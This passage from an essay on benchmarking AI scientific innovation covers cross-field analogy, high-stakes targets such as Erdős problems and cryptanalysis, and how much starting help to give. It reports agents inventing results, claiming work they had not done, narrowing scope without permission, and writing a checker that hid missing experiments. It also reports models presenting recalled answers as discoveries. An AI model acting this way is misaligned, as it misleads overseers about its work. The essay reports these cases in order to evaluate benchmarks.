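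The paper's other main conclusion is that models fail when a solution needs an analogy from another field. The evidence for this is thin, consisting of a few examples and a clustering of the proposals into 11 types. In one example, the published solution sped up AI agents by borrowing a trick from computer processors, which start on work before it is clear whether the work will be needed. Two models instead suggested routine improvements, such as storing earlier results.

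In another example, the published solution used spiking networks and predictive coding, two ideas from neuroscience, to make a neural network's confidence more reliable. The models proposed standard probabilistic methods, which Mishra and colleagues themselves call technically sound. If a standard method is enough, the problem doesn't require neuroscience, so a model that doesn't use it hasn't failed.

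Newer models drew on more fields when researchers changed the request. In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) first asked three models for solutions from other fields. The 150 answers to a typical problem came from only seven or eight fields. The researchers then had the models list the objects and relations in the problem and look for another field with the same relations. This produced about three and a half times as many fields, and a model judge rated more than half of the solutions as novel.

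Shen and colleagues also built one solution for each of four biomedical problems. One predicted the properties of short genetic sequences from where patterns occur in them, an idea borrowed from chess programs, which give a piece a different value on each square. It helped set new records on two of six datasets. Another used a method from economics to predict how cells respond to an intervention, and cut one measure of error from 1.65 to 0.13.

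Working programs are much better evidence than proposals. But the team built one promising idea per problem, so the results don't give a success rate for the ideas in general. Naming a distant field as the source of an idea can also make the idea seem further from the problem than it is. The method from economics was the finite mixture model, a standard statistical tool that a biologist could have found in a textbook.

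Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchBench*, isolated the step of finding the outside idea. They used language models to split 1,386 papers from 12 disciplines into a research question, a survey of the background, one or more "inspirations", and a hypothesis. In symbols,

h = f(b, i₁, …, i_k),

where h is the hypothesis, b the background and each i an inspiration. For backpropagation, the usual way to train a neural network, the background is multi-layer logistic regression and the inspiration is the chain rule from calculus. Automatic checks ask whether each inspiration is necessary and whether together they are enough. Five doctoral students examined 62 of the papers and found no major problem in 92% of them.

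The model under test sees the question and about 75 papers, including two or three real inspirations, and picks three. GPT-4o found 46% of the real inspirations, compared with 4% for random picks. A third of the decoys came from unrelated disciplines and were easy to dismiss, as were most of the papers from elsewhere in the same discipline. A system that could only recognize papers close to the question and guessed among them would find about 11%. GPT-4o did far better, but Jung and colleagues point out that the inspirations don't have to come from another field. In a sample of 100 errors, 23 occurred because the model missed a helpful paper from another discipline that used different terms.

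Jung and colleagues' test does require the borrowed idea to come from a different topic. Each of its 1,300 problems comes with 150 decoys and one paper whose idea the original researchers borrowed. The language model MiMo-V2.6-Pro put the right paper in its top ten 81% of the time, compared with 26% for the best search program and 7% for chance. The problems come from papers published between 2010 and 2025, so the model may have memorized some of the pairings. With that reservation, current models seem good at recognizing a useful idea from another field when it is on a short list. A researcher with an unsolved problem has no such list. Shen and colleagues got a narrow range of answers from a simple request, which suggests that coming up with the idea without a list is harder.

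### Hard for people or hard for models

People find it hard to connect distant fields largely because few of them know both. Models have this problem much less. Liu, Dubova and colleagues cite a high estimate that a person has encountered 1.7 billion words by the age of 60, while three of the models in their study trained on at least 15 trillion tokens each. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes literature searches in which GPT-5 found connections hidden by differences in vocabulary between disciplines.

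A task that impresses a panel of experts may be easy for a model that has read about all of their fields. Sauer was struck that one trick had solved two very different problems, but they were far apart in terms of human specialties, and that distance may make little difference to how hard the task is for such a model.

Other results suggest that such tasks are harder for models. *NatureBench* (2026) compares AI agents with the best published results on 90 scientific tasks. The median shortfall, on the benchmark's own scale, was 0.21 for the 15 tasks that draw on several fields and 0.13 for the other 75. Nine of the ten agents showed this pattern. In *XDomainBench* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), models work through conversations that combine up to four fields. The large models succeeded in 38.7% of conversations about one field, 28.1% with two, 26.7% with three and 27.1% with four. Nearly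 all of the fall by this measure came with the second field, although Gong and colleagues describe a collapse in reasoning as fields are added. They combined neighbouring fields, so the results provide little evidence about distant ones.

Even a clear drop in scores on tasks that span several fields doesn't show that combining the fields is difficult. Suppose a model gets the physics part of a task right 70% of the time and the biology part right 60% of the time. If the task requires both and the model's mistakes are independent, it will succeed 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the time even if combining the parts adds no difficulty. A designer should compare the model's actual score with this product. A score of 40% would suggest that combining the parts adds little difficulty, while a score of 10% would suggest that it is the main difficulty.

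### Finding people to grade the answers

*Sparking Scientific Creativity via LLM-Driven Interdisciplinary Inspiration*, a 2026 paper, cites a finding that only 5% of cross-domain work involves close collaboration between distant fields. Referees who know two distant fields are likely to be just as rare.

A benchmark could recruit one expert from each field, but each might trust the part they don't understand. For example, a study might apply a new statistical method to thousands of cells that all came from the same three mice. If the biologist accepts the statistics and the statistician accepts that the cells are independent samples, neither will notice the error.

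It helps to choose tasks where finding the answer requires knowledge of two fields but checking it requires knowledge of only one, or none. The doctors who tested Swanson's idea didn't have to be experts on fish oil. Lean checks every proof by the same rules, whichever branches of mathematics the proof draws on.

### Withholding the second field

The neuroscience example in *AInstein* shows that a problem may not need two fields even if its published solution used both. This limits the necessity check in *ResearchBench*, which tests what the published hypothesis needed, not what every possible answer would need.

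The most direct test is to remove the second field. Han and colleagues did something similar with images. They removed or revised questions that could be answered from the text alone, then ran all 28 models with and without the images. For a task that spans fields, the designer could give a system a closed library and vary the library's contents. The success rates in this table are invented.

| Contents of the library | Task A | Task B |
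|---|---|---|
| Both fields | 30% | 30% |
| First field only | 28% | 4% |
| First field and an unrelated one | 29% | 5% |

Unlike Task A, Task B appears to need the second field. The last row is a check that the system benefits from the second field in particular, not just from having more to read.

This test's weakness is that a model remembers much of what it read in training. Removing every calculus book from the library wouldn't stop a model from using the chain rule. The test works best when the second field's contribution is a recent result that the model can't have seen. Otherwise, someone would have to train a model without the field, which is expensive, and difficult because traces of a field turn up everywhere. Jung and colleagues removed whole areas of science, such as the health sciences, from the data for the final stage of training search models, but the models had probably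 read plenty about health before then.

A designer can also test the problem itself by giving specialists or a well-tuned program from the first field a generous budget to solve it. If they succeed with their usual methods, the problem doesn't belong in this part of the benchmark. If they fail, the problem may need methods from another field, or it may just be hard.

A long history of failure can wrongly suggest that a problem needs methods from another field. In 1896, two mathematicians independently used complex analysis to prove the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out. For decades, many experts doubted that it could be proved without complex analysis, but Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found such proofs in the late 1940s. A benchmark shouldn't mark such a solution down for using only one field, since finding it may be more impressive than connecting the expected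 fields.

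## High-stakes targets

A high-stakes target is one whose solution people would value even if nobody were testing AI. For example, mathematicians had known for fifty years that the prime number theorem was true when Selberg and Erdős proved it without complex analysis. Mathematicians had still wanted such a proof because they hoped it would teach them something new about prime numbers.

A problem's stakes are separate from its difficulty and fame. Reassembling a shredded telephone directory would be very difficult, but nobody needs the result. The identity of Jack the Ripper is a famous mystery, but solving it would change very little. A slightly better catalyst for making fertilizer could be worth a fortune, though most people have never heard of the problem.

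### What failed attempts show

Valuable problems attract able people, who would probably have solved them already if a routine variation on a known method were enough. An AI system's solution to such a problem is therefore less likely to be a routine variation than its solution to a problem nobody had tried.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how strong the argument is. Suppose a problem has a 50% chance of having an easy solution. One in ten easy solutions is of a kind that nobody in the field would think to try. For the rest, each expert who tries seriously has an independent 20% chance of finding the solution. An AI system solves 30% of the problems that have an easy solution and 3% of the others.

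| Experts who tried and failed | Chance that an easy solution exists | The same chance after an AI system solves the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 91% |
| 3 | 36% | 85% |
| 10 | 16% | 66% |
| 50 | 9% | 50% |

A problem that fifty experts have failed to solve probably has no easy solution. If an AI system solves it, the probability that an easy solution exists rises to 50%, because the system is ten times as likely to succeed when there is one. More failed attempts by experts would hardly lower this probability, before or after the system's success, because any easy solution that remains is one that people in the field wouldn't think of.

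A small change that everyone missed sometimes solves a real problem. The sensitivity conjecture, which concerns how much a yes-or-no function can depend on single bits of its input, was open for almost thirty years. In 2019, Hao Huang proved it in about two pages by changing some of the 1s in a standard matrix to −1s and applying a textbook theorem. Mathematicians admired the proof, so a small change can be a real insight. The length of a solution and the number of earlier failures don't show whether the change was clever or routine.

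Failed attempts are also evidence only about the routes people tried. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, mathematicians generally believed the unit distance conjecture, so more of them probably looked for a proof than for a counterexample. OpenAI's model found a counterexample in May 2026, using tools from a distant branch of mathematics. Within days, mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems, which is a good sign that the solution mattered.

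### Four tiers of notability

Epoch AI sorts the *FrontierMath* open problems into four tiers of notability, meaning how much a solution would matter to specialists and others. The table gives a shortened definition of each tier and an example from the pilot release.

| Tier | Who would care about a solution | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least two independent teams have worked on the problem, which is at least ten years old, but it isn't a priority for any large research programme | Networks of a given size that avoid certain patterns |
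| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy with this as typical work, but few people outside the subfield would notice | Surfaces of a certain type with as many singular points as desired |
| Major advance | A typical researcher in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably learn the outline | A polynomial with a rare kind of symmetry called M23 |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it | A procedure that decides whether passing a knot's string through itself once can undo it |

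In the pilot, the mathematicians who contributed problems estimated that between two and a hundred mathematicians had seriously attempted each one. They also guessed how long the person best able to solve each problem would need for an even chance of success, with answers ranging from a week to ten years. They warned that these guesses might be no better than noise.

An editorial board of Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik later reviewed the submissions. When more than one tier seemed plausible, the editors leaned towards the lower one, because downgrading a problem after somebody solved it would be disappointing.

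Epoch AI describes the benchmark as a "preregistration of the interestingness" of its problems. Scientists preregister a study by publishing their plan before they see the data, so that they can't adjust it to suit the results. Epoch AI also published some reasons for discounting a future solution. For example, an existing paper might already contain most of the solution, or a company might have used a month of supercomputer time on a search.

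The lowest tier is defined by age and effort, and the other three by who would care. All four depend on mathematicians' tastes, which differ even within the board. In the editors' commentary for Epoch AI, Litt writes of the problems, "Some I frankly do not care for", but defers to the specialists.

### Problems that lost their place

Not all of the advance ratings have held up. An AI system had already produced a solution to one problem when Epoch AI removed it on 5 March 2026. According to the benchmark's list of changes, Epoch AI had decided that no solution to the problem would be publishable in its own right.

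A second problem was removed on 31 July. The task was to find large hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points, that avoid a certain pattern. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price had obtained a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, and Epoch AI congratulated them in *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Will Brian, who contributed the problem, called the result "an exciting solution to a problem I find very interesting" and planned to publish it. Epoch AI now states in *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* that the problem fell below the minimum standard of notability, regardless of the content of the AI's solution.

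Brian had wondered whether the AI's approach might work, but it had seemed hard to carry out. The model may therefore deserve more credit for carrying out the idea than for having it. Three other models solved the problem in at least one of four attempts, while three older ones failed all four. These results are useful information about the models even if few mathematicians care about the hypergraphs.

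Both problems removed for low notability had AI solutions, and the list of changes shows no unsolved problem removed for that reason. The editors may well have been right about both, but it is hard to judge a problem's importance fairly after several models have solved it, because it looks easier than it did before.

If editors re-examine only the solved problems, they can make AI look worse than it is. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 50 problems matter less than the editors thought, and AI systems have solved six problems, including four of those 20. The success rate is 12%. Removing only the four solved ones lowers it to 2 out of 46, or about 4%, whereas removing all 20 gives 2 out of 30, or about 7%. (Epoch AI doesn't publish percentage scores for this benchmark, but readers who compare solved and unsolved problems within a tier could still be misled.)

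A better policy would be to re-rate every problem at the same time and keep the original ratings on record. Ideally, the raters wouldn't know which problems AI had solved, though that is difficult when the solutions are public.

### Bloom's choice of 68 problems

Bloom has criticised using all the problems on the Erdős website as a benchmark, because they vary so much in difficulty, importance and the effort people have put into them. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom therefore chose 68 of the 652 that were still open. The main criterion, according to Adamczewski and Bloom, was that a proof and a disproof would each interest many people in the field and merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it.

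Bloom set no upper limit on difficulty. Erdős offered prizes that reflected how important or difficult a problem seemed, but Bloom's selection doesn't follow them closely. It includes many problems without a prize and omits some with large ones.

Solving one problem also shouldn't immediately solve another. However, seven of the 68 problems concern Sidon sets, sets of whole numbers in which no two different pairs have the same sum. A single insight might solve all seven, although Bloom would find this surprising. Seven solutions from one insight would be weaker evidence of repeated innovation than seven solutions to unrelated problems.

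Bloom calls the choice very personal and subjective. Still, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports his rough estimate that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August 2026, out of a much larger total.

The early results suggest that most of the problems are as hard as they look. GPT-6 Astra solved two under the standard rules and three more in a less systematic series of attempts with larger budgets. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, and 172 of them, on most of the remaining problems, produced nothing.

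Problem 74 may be an exception. GPT-6 Astra disproved it in all six attempts, once for only $47. The problem was either easier than it looked or unusually well suited to AI models, and mathematicians will have to study the counterexample to find out which.

### Choosing targets outside mathematics

Most fields have no equivalent of the Erdős website, so designers have to collect the problems themselves. For TRACES, the benchmark in the Apodex report, Wang and colleagues had ten researchers with doctorates spend two months on this. They began with 561 industries and rated each on how well its hardest problems suited a long investigation by an AI system, how valuable solutions would be, and how easily a solution could reach customers.

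For value, they used the higher of an industry's scientific and commercial ratings instead of the average. An industry rated 9 out of 10 for science and 1 for commerce would get 9, while one rated 5 for each would get 5. Averaging would have given both industries 5.

Reviewers then chose ten fields, including genomic medicine, chip design and financial market data. All 423 problems, including the twenty in the first release, came from these fields. Wang and colleagues required an identifiable beneficiary because they think a problem nobody would invest in solving is more likely to be an academic exercise.

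This is a sensible test for engineering, but it could exclude a lot of basic science. For example, it would probably have been hard to find a buyer for an elementary proof of the prime number theorem. Access to customers also matters more to a company that wants to sell solutions than to a benchmark of innovation.

In some TRACES tasks, the designers already know the outcome and hide it from the AI system. These tasks resemble valuable problems, but rediscovering the answer has little value outside the benchmark. Tasks without a known outcome, such as ranking compounds for Parkinson's disease, have higher stakes in this sense.

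A designer who looks only at stakes may also choose problems that no amount of insight could solve. If physicists need a new detector to learn what dark matter is, an AI system's failure to work it out from existing data says nothing about its creativity. Michigan Institute for Computational Discovery and Engineering's *The Scientific Challenge Atlas* is a public list of important open problems that tries to avoid this by sorting problems into three groups:

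- Problems limited by reasoning, where the answer is implicit in existing data and theory but nobody has put it together.
- Problems limited by computing, where scientists have a model they trust but must search a huge number of possibilities.
- Problems limited by measurement, where the existing data can't determine the answer or the models aren't trustworthy enough.

The Atlas accepts the first two groups and excludes the third. Each entry must also state the question, what form an answer should take, and how to check it.

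The boundary can be hard to draw. Swanson got his idea about fish oil by reasoning from published papers, but doctors still needed a trial to test it. Scientists also can't always know in advance whether their data are sufficient, and determining that they are may be a large part of solving the problem. OpenAI, whose models may attempt the Atlas's problems, is one of the four institutions that have developed it so far.

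### Ideas whose value appears later

Choosing targets for their importance can steer research away from ideas whose importance nobody has recognised yet. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare such ideas to exaptations, biological traits that evolved for one purpose and later served another. For example, some jaw bones in early mammals' ancestors became parts of the middle ear. Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks impose an "exaptation tax" by making it harder for work with no immediate benefit to survive.

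One example is backpropagation. Its mathematical core appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis on numerical errors, which didn't mention neural networks. A panel rating the thesis in 1970 for its importance to AI would have had no reason to rate it highly. Another is the LSTM, a type of neural network published in 1997. Researchers paid it little attention for about a decade, while other methods did better on benchmarks, but it later powered voice assistants.

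One objection is that these ideas all succeeded in the end. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the ideas that were lost. They compare this to protecting species without knowing which will prove essential, and point to evidence that AI research has become less varied. This is a reasonable argument for keeping some variety, but not an estimate of how much has been lost because of benchmarks.

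Their argument is also mainly about how AI researchers judge one another's work. A test of AI models would do less harm if people treated it only as a test, but the Erdős problems suggest that they may not. Quanta Magazine reports that AI companies began to see the Erdős problems website as a benchmark and put large teams to work on it. Noga Alon, a mathematician who has solved dozens of the problems, has stopped working on them because AI now solves them.

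Lotfi and colleagues suggest that conferences use several scoring systems in parallel and choose partly at random among papers of sufficient quality. A benchmark could similarly draw a fifth of its tasks at random from problems that meet the other three criteria, regardless of how important they seem.

### Publicity and credit

The more important a problem is, the more a developer gains by announcing a solution, which adds to the reporting bias in public evidence. Quanta Magazine calls the Erdős problems "a series of PR coups" for technology companies. People outside the companies can also announce results too eagerly. On Christmas morning in 2025, Barreto announced what seemed to be the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later, someone else pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper.

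High stakes also make the division of credit more contentious. On 11 August 2026, Epoch AI marked the M23 problem as solved by humans, because one of the solvers had said that it was practically impossible to separate the human and AI contributions. The next day, it provisionally credited AI with solving another problem, which asked for a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. An Anthropic researcher had reported the solution and credited it to three people and Claude.

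Epoch AI relies heavily on solvers' accounts in these decisions, and solvers who work for a model's developer have an interest in how much credit the model gets. In September, Epoch AI added the label "human + AI" for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but didn't solve alone. The label describes such cases better, but applying it still depends on what the solvers disclose.

### Targets that are dangerous to solve in public

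Some solutions would be most valuable to criminals and hostile governments. For example, a weakness in a widely used method of cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private, can affect every system that relies on that method, and replacing it may take years.

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) contains 191 tasks in which AI agents look for weaknesses in cryptographic schemes, and a program checks whether they succeed. Most of the schemes are unsuccessful entries from competitions run by NIST, the US standards agency, and many tasks use weakened versions. These choices keep some of the benefit of real targets, which experts have studied, while reducing the danger.

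Researchers had already published practical ways to break 49 of the schemes. The five models in the main experiment broke between 65% and 86% of these, but they might have remembered the published work. Fluri and colleagues therefore checked the records of the successful runs for signs of recall. Some models immediately named a known result, while others rarely mentioned earlier work and analysed the scheme's code.

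The records can't settle the question, because a model can use something it remembers without saying so. In a few runs, a model mentioned a known weakness in the scheme but noted that it was supposed to work from first principles. Rules against looking up the answer may therefore lead models to present a memory as a discovery.

The team also gave three of the models the published explanation of each weakness. One model's successes rose from 36 to 45, while the others gained only two or three. A small gain is hard to interpret, since the model may already have known the explanation or may have struggled only with writing the program. In nearly half of the successful cases, the agent never opened the document containing the explanation.

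The most informative test used a scheme whose weakness became public in May 2026, after the models' reported training data ended. Four of six models succeeded on easier versions of the task, using a simpler method than the published one. None succeeded on the hardest versions or reproduced the published method. Fluri and colleagues consider this suggestive but not decisive. The test covers only one scheme, but it is better evidence of rediscovery than the records are, because the models probably couldn't have read the answer.

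On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. They reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two findings openly, but neither affected any system in use.

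Secrecy seems sensible here, but it prevents outsiders from knowing how many attempts the companies made, how much their experts helped, or how far the ideas went beyond earlier work. A high-stakes success can therefore be weak public evidence of innovation. Independent specialists could examine such results in private and publish only their verdict, though everyone else would have to trust them.

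Safeguards also make it hard to compare models on dangerous targets. Fluri and colleagues couldn't test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because the models' safeguards blocked the tasks, and they could use Claude Mythos 5 only through collaborators at Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic are now strengthening their safeguards against new attacks on widely used cryptography, so future scores on public benchmarks of this kind may reflect refusals more than ability.

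## Starting points that narrow the search

After choosing an important problem for a benchmark, the designer has to decide how much help to give the model. This help, the heuristic starting point, should narrow the search without containing the solution. The table gives examples for Swanson's problem of finding a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome, roughly in order of how much of the solution they reveal.

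| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Keyword | "Raynaud's syndrome" |
| Research direction | Look for something in the diet that reduces attacks |
| Analogy | Think of the blood as engine oil that gets too thick in the cold |
| Partial method | List substances that make blood less viscous, then look for any that nobody has tried on Raynaud's |
| Full baseline | A working program that ranks substances by the terms their papers share with papers on Raynaud's |

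The order is only rough, because a starting point's wording can matter more than its form. For example, the keyword "fish oil" would reveal more than anything in the table.

Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, measured how much a context gives away in bits:

information = log₂ P(S | I) − log₂ P(S)

Here S is the full description of a task, I is the shorter context given to a model, and P is the probability that a small language model assigns to S with or without that context. One task is to rank genes by how strongly their activity forms a pattern across a slice of tissue. A context that mentions only "features" on a lattice provides 11.2 bits, making the full description about 2,350 times as probable. A context that mentions genes and tissue provides 22.2 bits.

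This formula measures how much a context reveals about the task, but a designer would also want to know how much it reveals about the solution. If the solution is known but unpublished, the designer could use it as S and reject any starting point that makes the solution much easier to predict.

### What a shared start makes possible

When every system starts from the same point, graders can ask the same questions about every answer, check whether it is relevant, and notice when a system has replaced the problem with an easier one. If systems can start anywhere, one may submit a theory of dark matter and another a design for a battery, and no common standard will cover both.

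In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this idea. An AI agent receives a scientific paper with its code and data, and must write a follow-up paper in a direction proposed by one of the original authors. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, contributed 15 such problems in quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry and other fields. As far as they knew, nobody had published any of the follow-ups. About half the problems are exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum method can tolerate before its results become useless.

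One of the papers presents a quantum algorithm for simulating systems that lose energy. The set of possible follow-ups, which Lee and colleagues call S₁, is unlimited. The author's direction was to replace one component of the algorithm with another whose resource needs grow more slowly with problem size. This narrows S₁ to a smaller set, S₂. The author then listed the conditions a successful follow-up must meet, which narrows S₂ to S₃. A grader only has to decide whether a paper belongs to S₃, which is much easier than deciding whether it is good science.

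The conditions fall into three groups, and the agents see all of them in advance:

- Integrity: the paper contains no invented results and no claims that the agent's records contradict or can't support.
- Completeness: the agent has handed in all the required code, logs and other records.
- Sufficiency: the results meet the standard that the scientist set.

Nine agents attempted all 15 problems. They had no time limit, and the team restarted any that stopped too early, for up to five rounds. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity check, only one was complete, and none was sufficient. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match its code, in 85 it reported numbers that contradicted the records, and in 68 it claimed work the agent hadn't done. The 21 submissions that passed the integrity check came from GPT-6 Astra (11), GPT-5.6 Sol (6) and Claude Opus 5.5 (4).

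The grading is strict because a single failed item fails the whole condition. GPT-6 Astra passed about 84% of the items on its papers' contents and records. At that rate, an agent would pass a scientist's whole list of twenty such items only about 3% of the time, assuming that passing one item is independent of passing the others. Many failures also had little to do with ideas. In 128 submissions, the required files or records were inadequate, for example because there was no plan dated before the experiments. Only 83 submissions missed the scientist's scientific targets, though at least 31 of the other 52 failed the integrity check, so their results may not be real.

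The shared start made drift visible. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found that in 21 the agent had reduced the scope of the work without permission. In another run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two sizes, but its program scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a checker that took its list of experiments from that program, so the checker reported that all 41 scheduled runs were finished. Someone who had only the final paper, and no plan to compare it with, could easily have overlooked the missing size.

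### What the model judge leaves uncertain

GPT-6 Astra graded every submission, including its own, which scored highest. This doesn't prove favouritism, but GPT-5.6 Sol was unusually generous to OpenAI's models when it judged proofs for *OpenProblemBench*.

To check the judge, Lee and colleagues asked the original authors to assess papers by three other agents, without telling them which agent wrote which paper. The judge's verdicts matched all 41 of the authors' judgements about whether a paper had achieved its goal. It did worse on scientific quality and impact. The lists of conditions covered 75% of the authors' 73 criticisms, and the judge's verdicts matched 64% of those covered, so it reproduced only about half of them overall.

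Because this comparison starts from faults that the experts found, it can show that the judge misses real faults, but not how often the judge reports faults that don't exist. The authors also weren't asked to confirm the integrity failures, so the figure of 114 depends mainly on the judge. When GPT-6 Astra graded 52 submissions four times each, all four overall grades matched for 86.5% of them, but a judge can repeat the same mistake four times. Favouritism doesn't seem to explain the absence of any full success, because the judge failed its own papers too, but excessive strictness could.

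Even a perfect judge would mostly measure how well agents carry out someone else's idea, because the scientist had already decided what was worth doing. The agents still had to choose methods and experiments, and some of the conditions concerned originality.

### Less information and rarer ideas

Xu and colleagues tested whether a detailed start makes ideas worse. Their title comes from Campbell's theory of creativity, but their models didn't vary ideas at random. Each model received some information about a task and searched for a published paper with a mechanism that might be worth borrowing. It then received the full task description and wrote a program that used the mechanism. The experiment therefore limited only the information each model had while choosing an idea.

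Five models worked on 12 tasks from biology, spacecraft navigation, machine learning and neuroscience, with 112 proposals for each combination of model, task and amount of information. Xu and colleagues scored the proposals with Simonton's formula. Utility came from running the programs, and a model judge estimated how hard it would have been to predict that an idea would work. Originality meant rarity among the model's own proposals:

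originality = 1 − log g / log n,

where n is the number of proposals and g is the number that express the same idea. With 112 proposals, a unique idea scores 1 and an idea that appears ten times scores 0.51.

The table compares limited information with the full task description, using the same prompt otherwise.

| Measure | Limited information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| Originality, average | 0.955 | 0.926 |
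| Non-obviousness, average | 0.713 | 0.609 |
| Utility, top 1% of proposals | 0.571 | 0.524 |
| Creativity, top 1% of proposals | 0.530 | 0.462 |

The share of proposals in the top 1% for their task, by creativity or by utility, also generally fell as the amount of information rose.

The differences in originality and non-obviousness are large compared with their standard errors. The difference in utility is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance, although a paired comparison might be more precise because both conditions used the same tasks. Utility was between 0.51 and 0.53 under three other prompts, so the best ideas seem to have worked about equally well however the models found them. The experiment is good evidence that detailed information makes ideas more alike and more predictable, but weak evidence that it makes the best ones less useful.

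Researchers with doctorates also rated 150 successful proposals for non-obviousness. The proposals made with limited information averaged 3.64 out of 5, compared with 2.97 for proposals from a prompt that asked for analogies. This supports the method as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of limiting information, because the prompts also had different instructions.

Xu and colleagues explain the effect with a simple model. Each idea i has a score aᵢ for how strongly people or models associate it with the task, and the chance of proposing it is

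P(i) = e^(λaᵢ) / (e^(λa₁) + e^(λa₂) + … + e^(λa_K)),

where K is the number of possible ideas and λ grows with the amount of information. As an invented example, suppose there is one familiar idea with a score of 2 and nine unfamiliar ones with a score of 0.

| λ | Chance of the familiar idea, per attempt | Chance of one particular unfamiliar idea, per attempt | Chance of finding that unfamiliar idea in 20 attempts |
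|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 88% |
| 1 | 45% | 6% | 72% |
| 2 | 86% | 1.6% | 27% |

More information makes the best idea much harder to find if that idea is unfamiliar, but helps a lot if it is familiar. Xu and colleagues can derive a loss of utility only by assuming that better ideas are less closely associated with the task, which is probably true for some problems and false for others.

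### Single keywords and complete baselines

*Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced LiveIdeaBench, which gives a model one of 1,180 keywords from 22 fields and asks for a scientific idea. Ruan and colleagues argue that a prompt with abstracts or whole papers mainly tests how well a model combines that material, while a single keyword forces it to rely on what it already knows.

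A keyword leaves a lot of freedom, but it doesn't state a problem, so we can't check whether an idea solves one. The model judges' scores also depend heavily on the instructions that surround the keyword. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran five procedures for generating ideas on 40 of the keywords. With GPT-5.4, average originality ranged from 4.69 to 7.16 out of 10, depending on the procedure. Replacing GPT-5.4 with GLM-5.2 within the same procedure never changed the average by more than one point. Comparing models on the same keywords may therefore also require using the same procedure.

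At the other extreme, each of the 140 tasks in *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asks an agent to improve one component of a machine-learning system, starting with the complete code of at least three existing methods. These include the best one the team could reproduce, so an agent that only retrieves a known method is unlikely to win. The agent can edit only part of the code. The team made this part just large enough to contain every established strong method for the problem, and checked that each method reproduced its published performance when written within it.

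Lyu and colleagues tested five models on the full set of tasks. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 36.0 points, while the best human methods averaged 42.6, though models have improved a lot since. The team also compared a prompt that asked for scientific innovation with one that asked for engineering optimization, such as tuning parameters and applying known techniques. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well with both, but the other models did better with the optimization prompt, especially after several rounds.

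This suggests that tuning a method was easier for the weaker models than inventing one. It also shows that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more innovation, even on a benchmark built to measure innovation. Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the baselines and presented the result as new.

The team looked for the same pattern in the code with a weighted average,

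q = (s₁β₁ + s₂β₂ + …) / (s₁ + s₂ + …),

where sᵢ is the similarity of the agent's code to baseline i and βᵢ is that baseline's score. If an agent's code has a similarity of 0.1 to a baseline that scores 20 and 0.3 to one that scores 50, then q is 42.5. Agents with a higher q tended to score higher themselves. Lyu and colleagues see this as a sign of imitation, particularly by the weaker models. It may be, but a real improvement on the best baseline would also share much of its code. The agents always had the baselines, so these results can't show whether hiding them would have led to newer ideas.

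### How narrow the start should be

Constraints seem to make measurement easier but reduce some of the innovation a benchmark is meant to measure. The conditions in *Into the Unknown* made unsolved problems gradable, but the scientists supplied the main ideas. Xu and colleagues' models proposed more predictable ideas when given detailed task information.

But freedom alone doesn't produce innovation. When Lyu and colleagues let agents edit more of the code, the agents often made irrelevant changes that lowered their scores. The loss of originality in Xu and colleagues' experiment was also small, at 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

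A designer can avoid part of the conflict by being strict about the goal and how results are checked while revealing little about the method. A research direction is probably the best default for most tasks. Unlike a keyword, it defines what would count as progress, and it gives the model less to imitate than a full baseline does. The designer could also describe the problem abstractly, record the model's ideas, and only then provide the details needed to carry them out.

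Another option is to run each task with several starting points. A system that succeeds with only a direction has shown more than a system that also needs a partial method. This requires more runs, but it would show how much help each system needs, which a single score can't show.

### Training cut-offs as starting points

A designer can also control the starting point by limiting what a model learns in training. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis would regard a system that succeeded as artificial general intelligence.

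The cut-off date determines how much of the theory the system is given. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, which together go much of the way to general relativity. A cut-off at the end of 1904 would exclude both, but Hendrik Lorentz had by then published the equations that relate the measurements of observers in relative motion, the mathematical core of special relativity. A retrieving null generator could reproduce these equations. Einstein's new contribution was to derive them from two simple principles without an ether, the supposed medium for light, so a fair test would have to grade the explanation as well as the equations.

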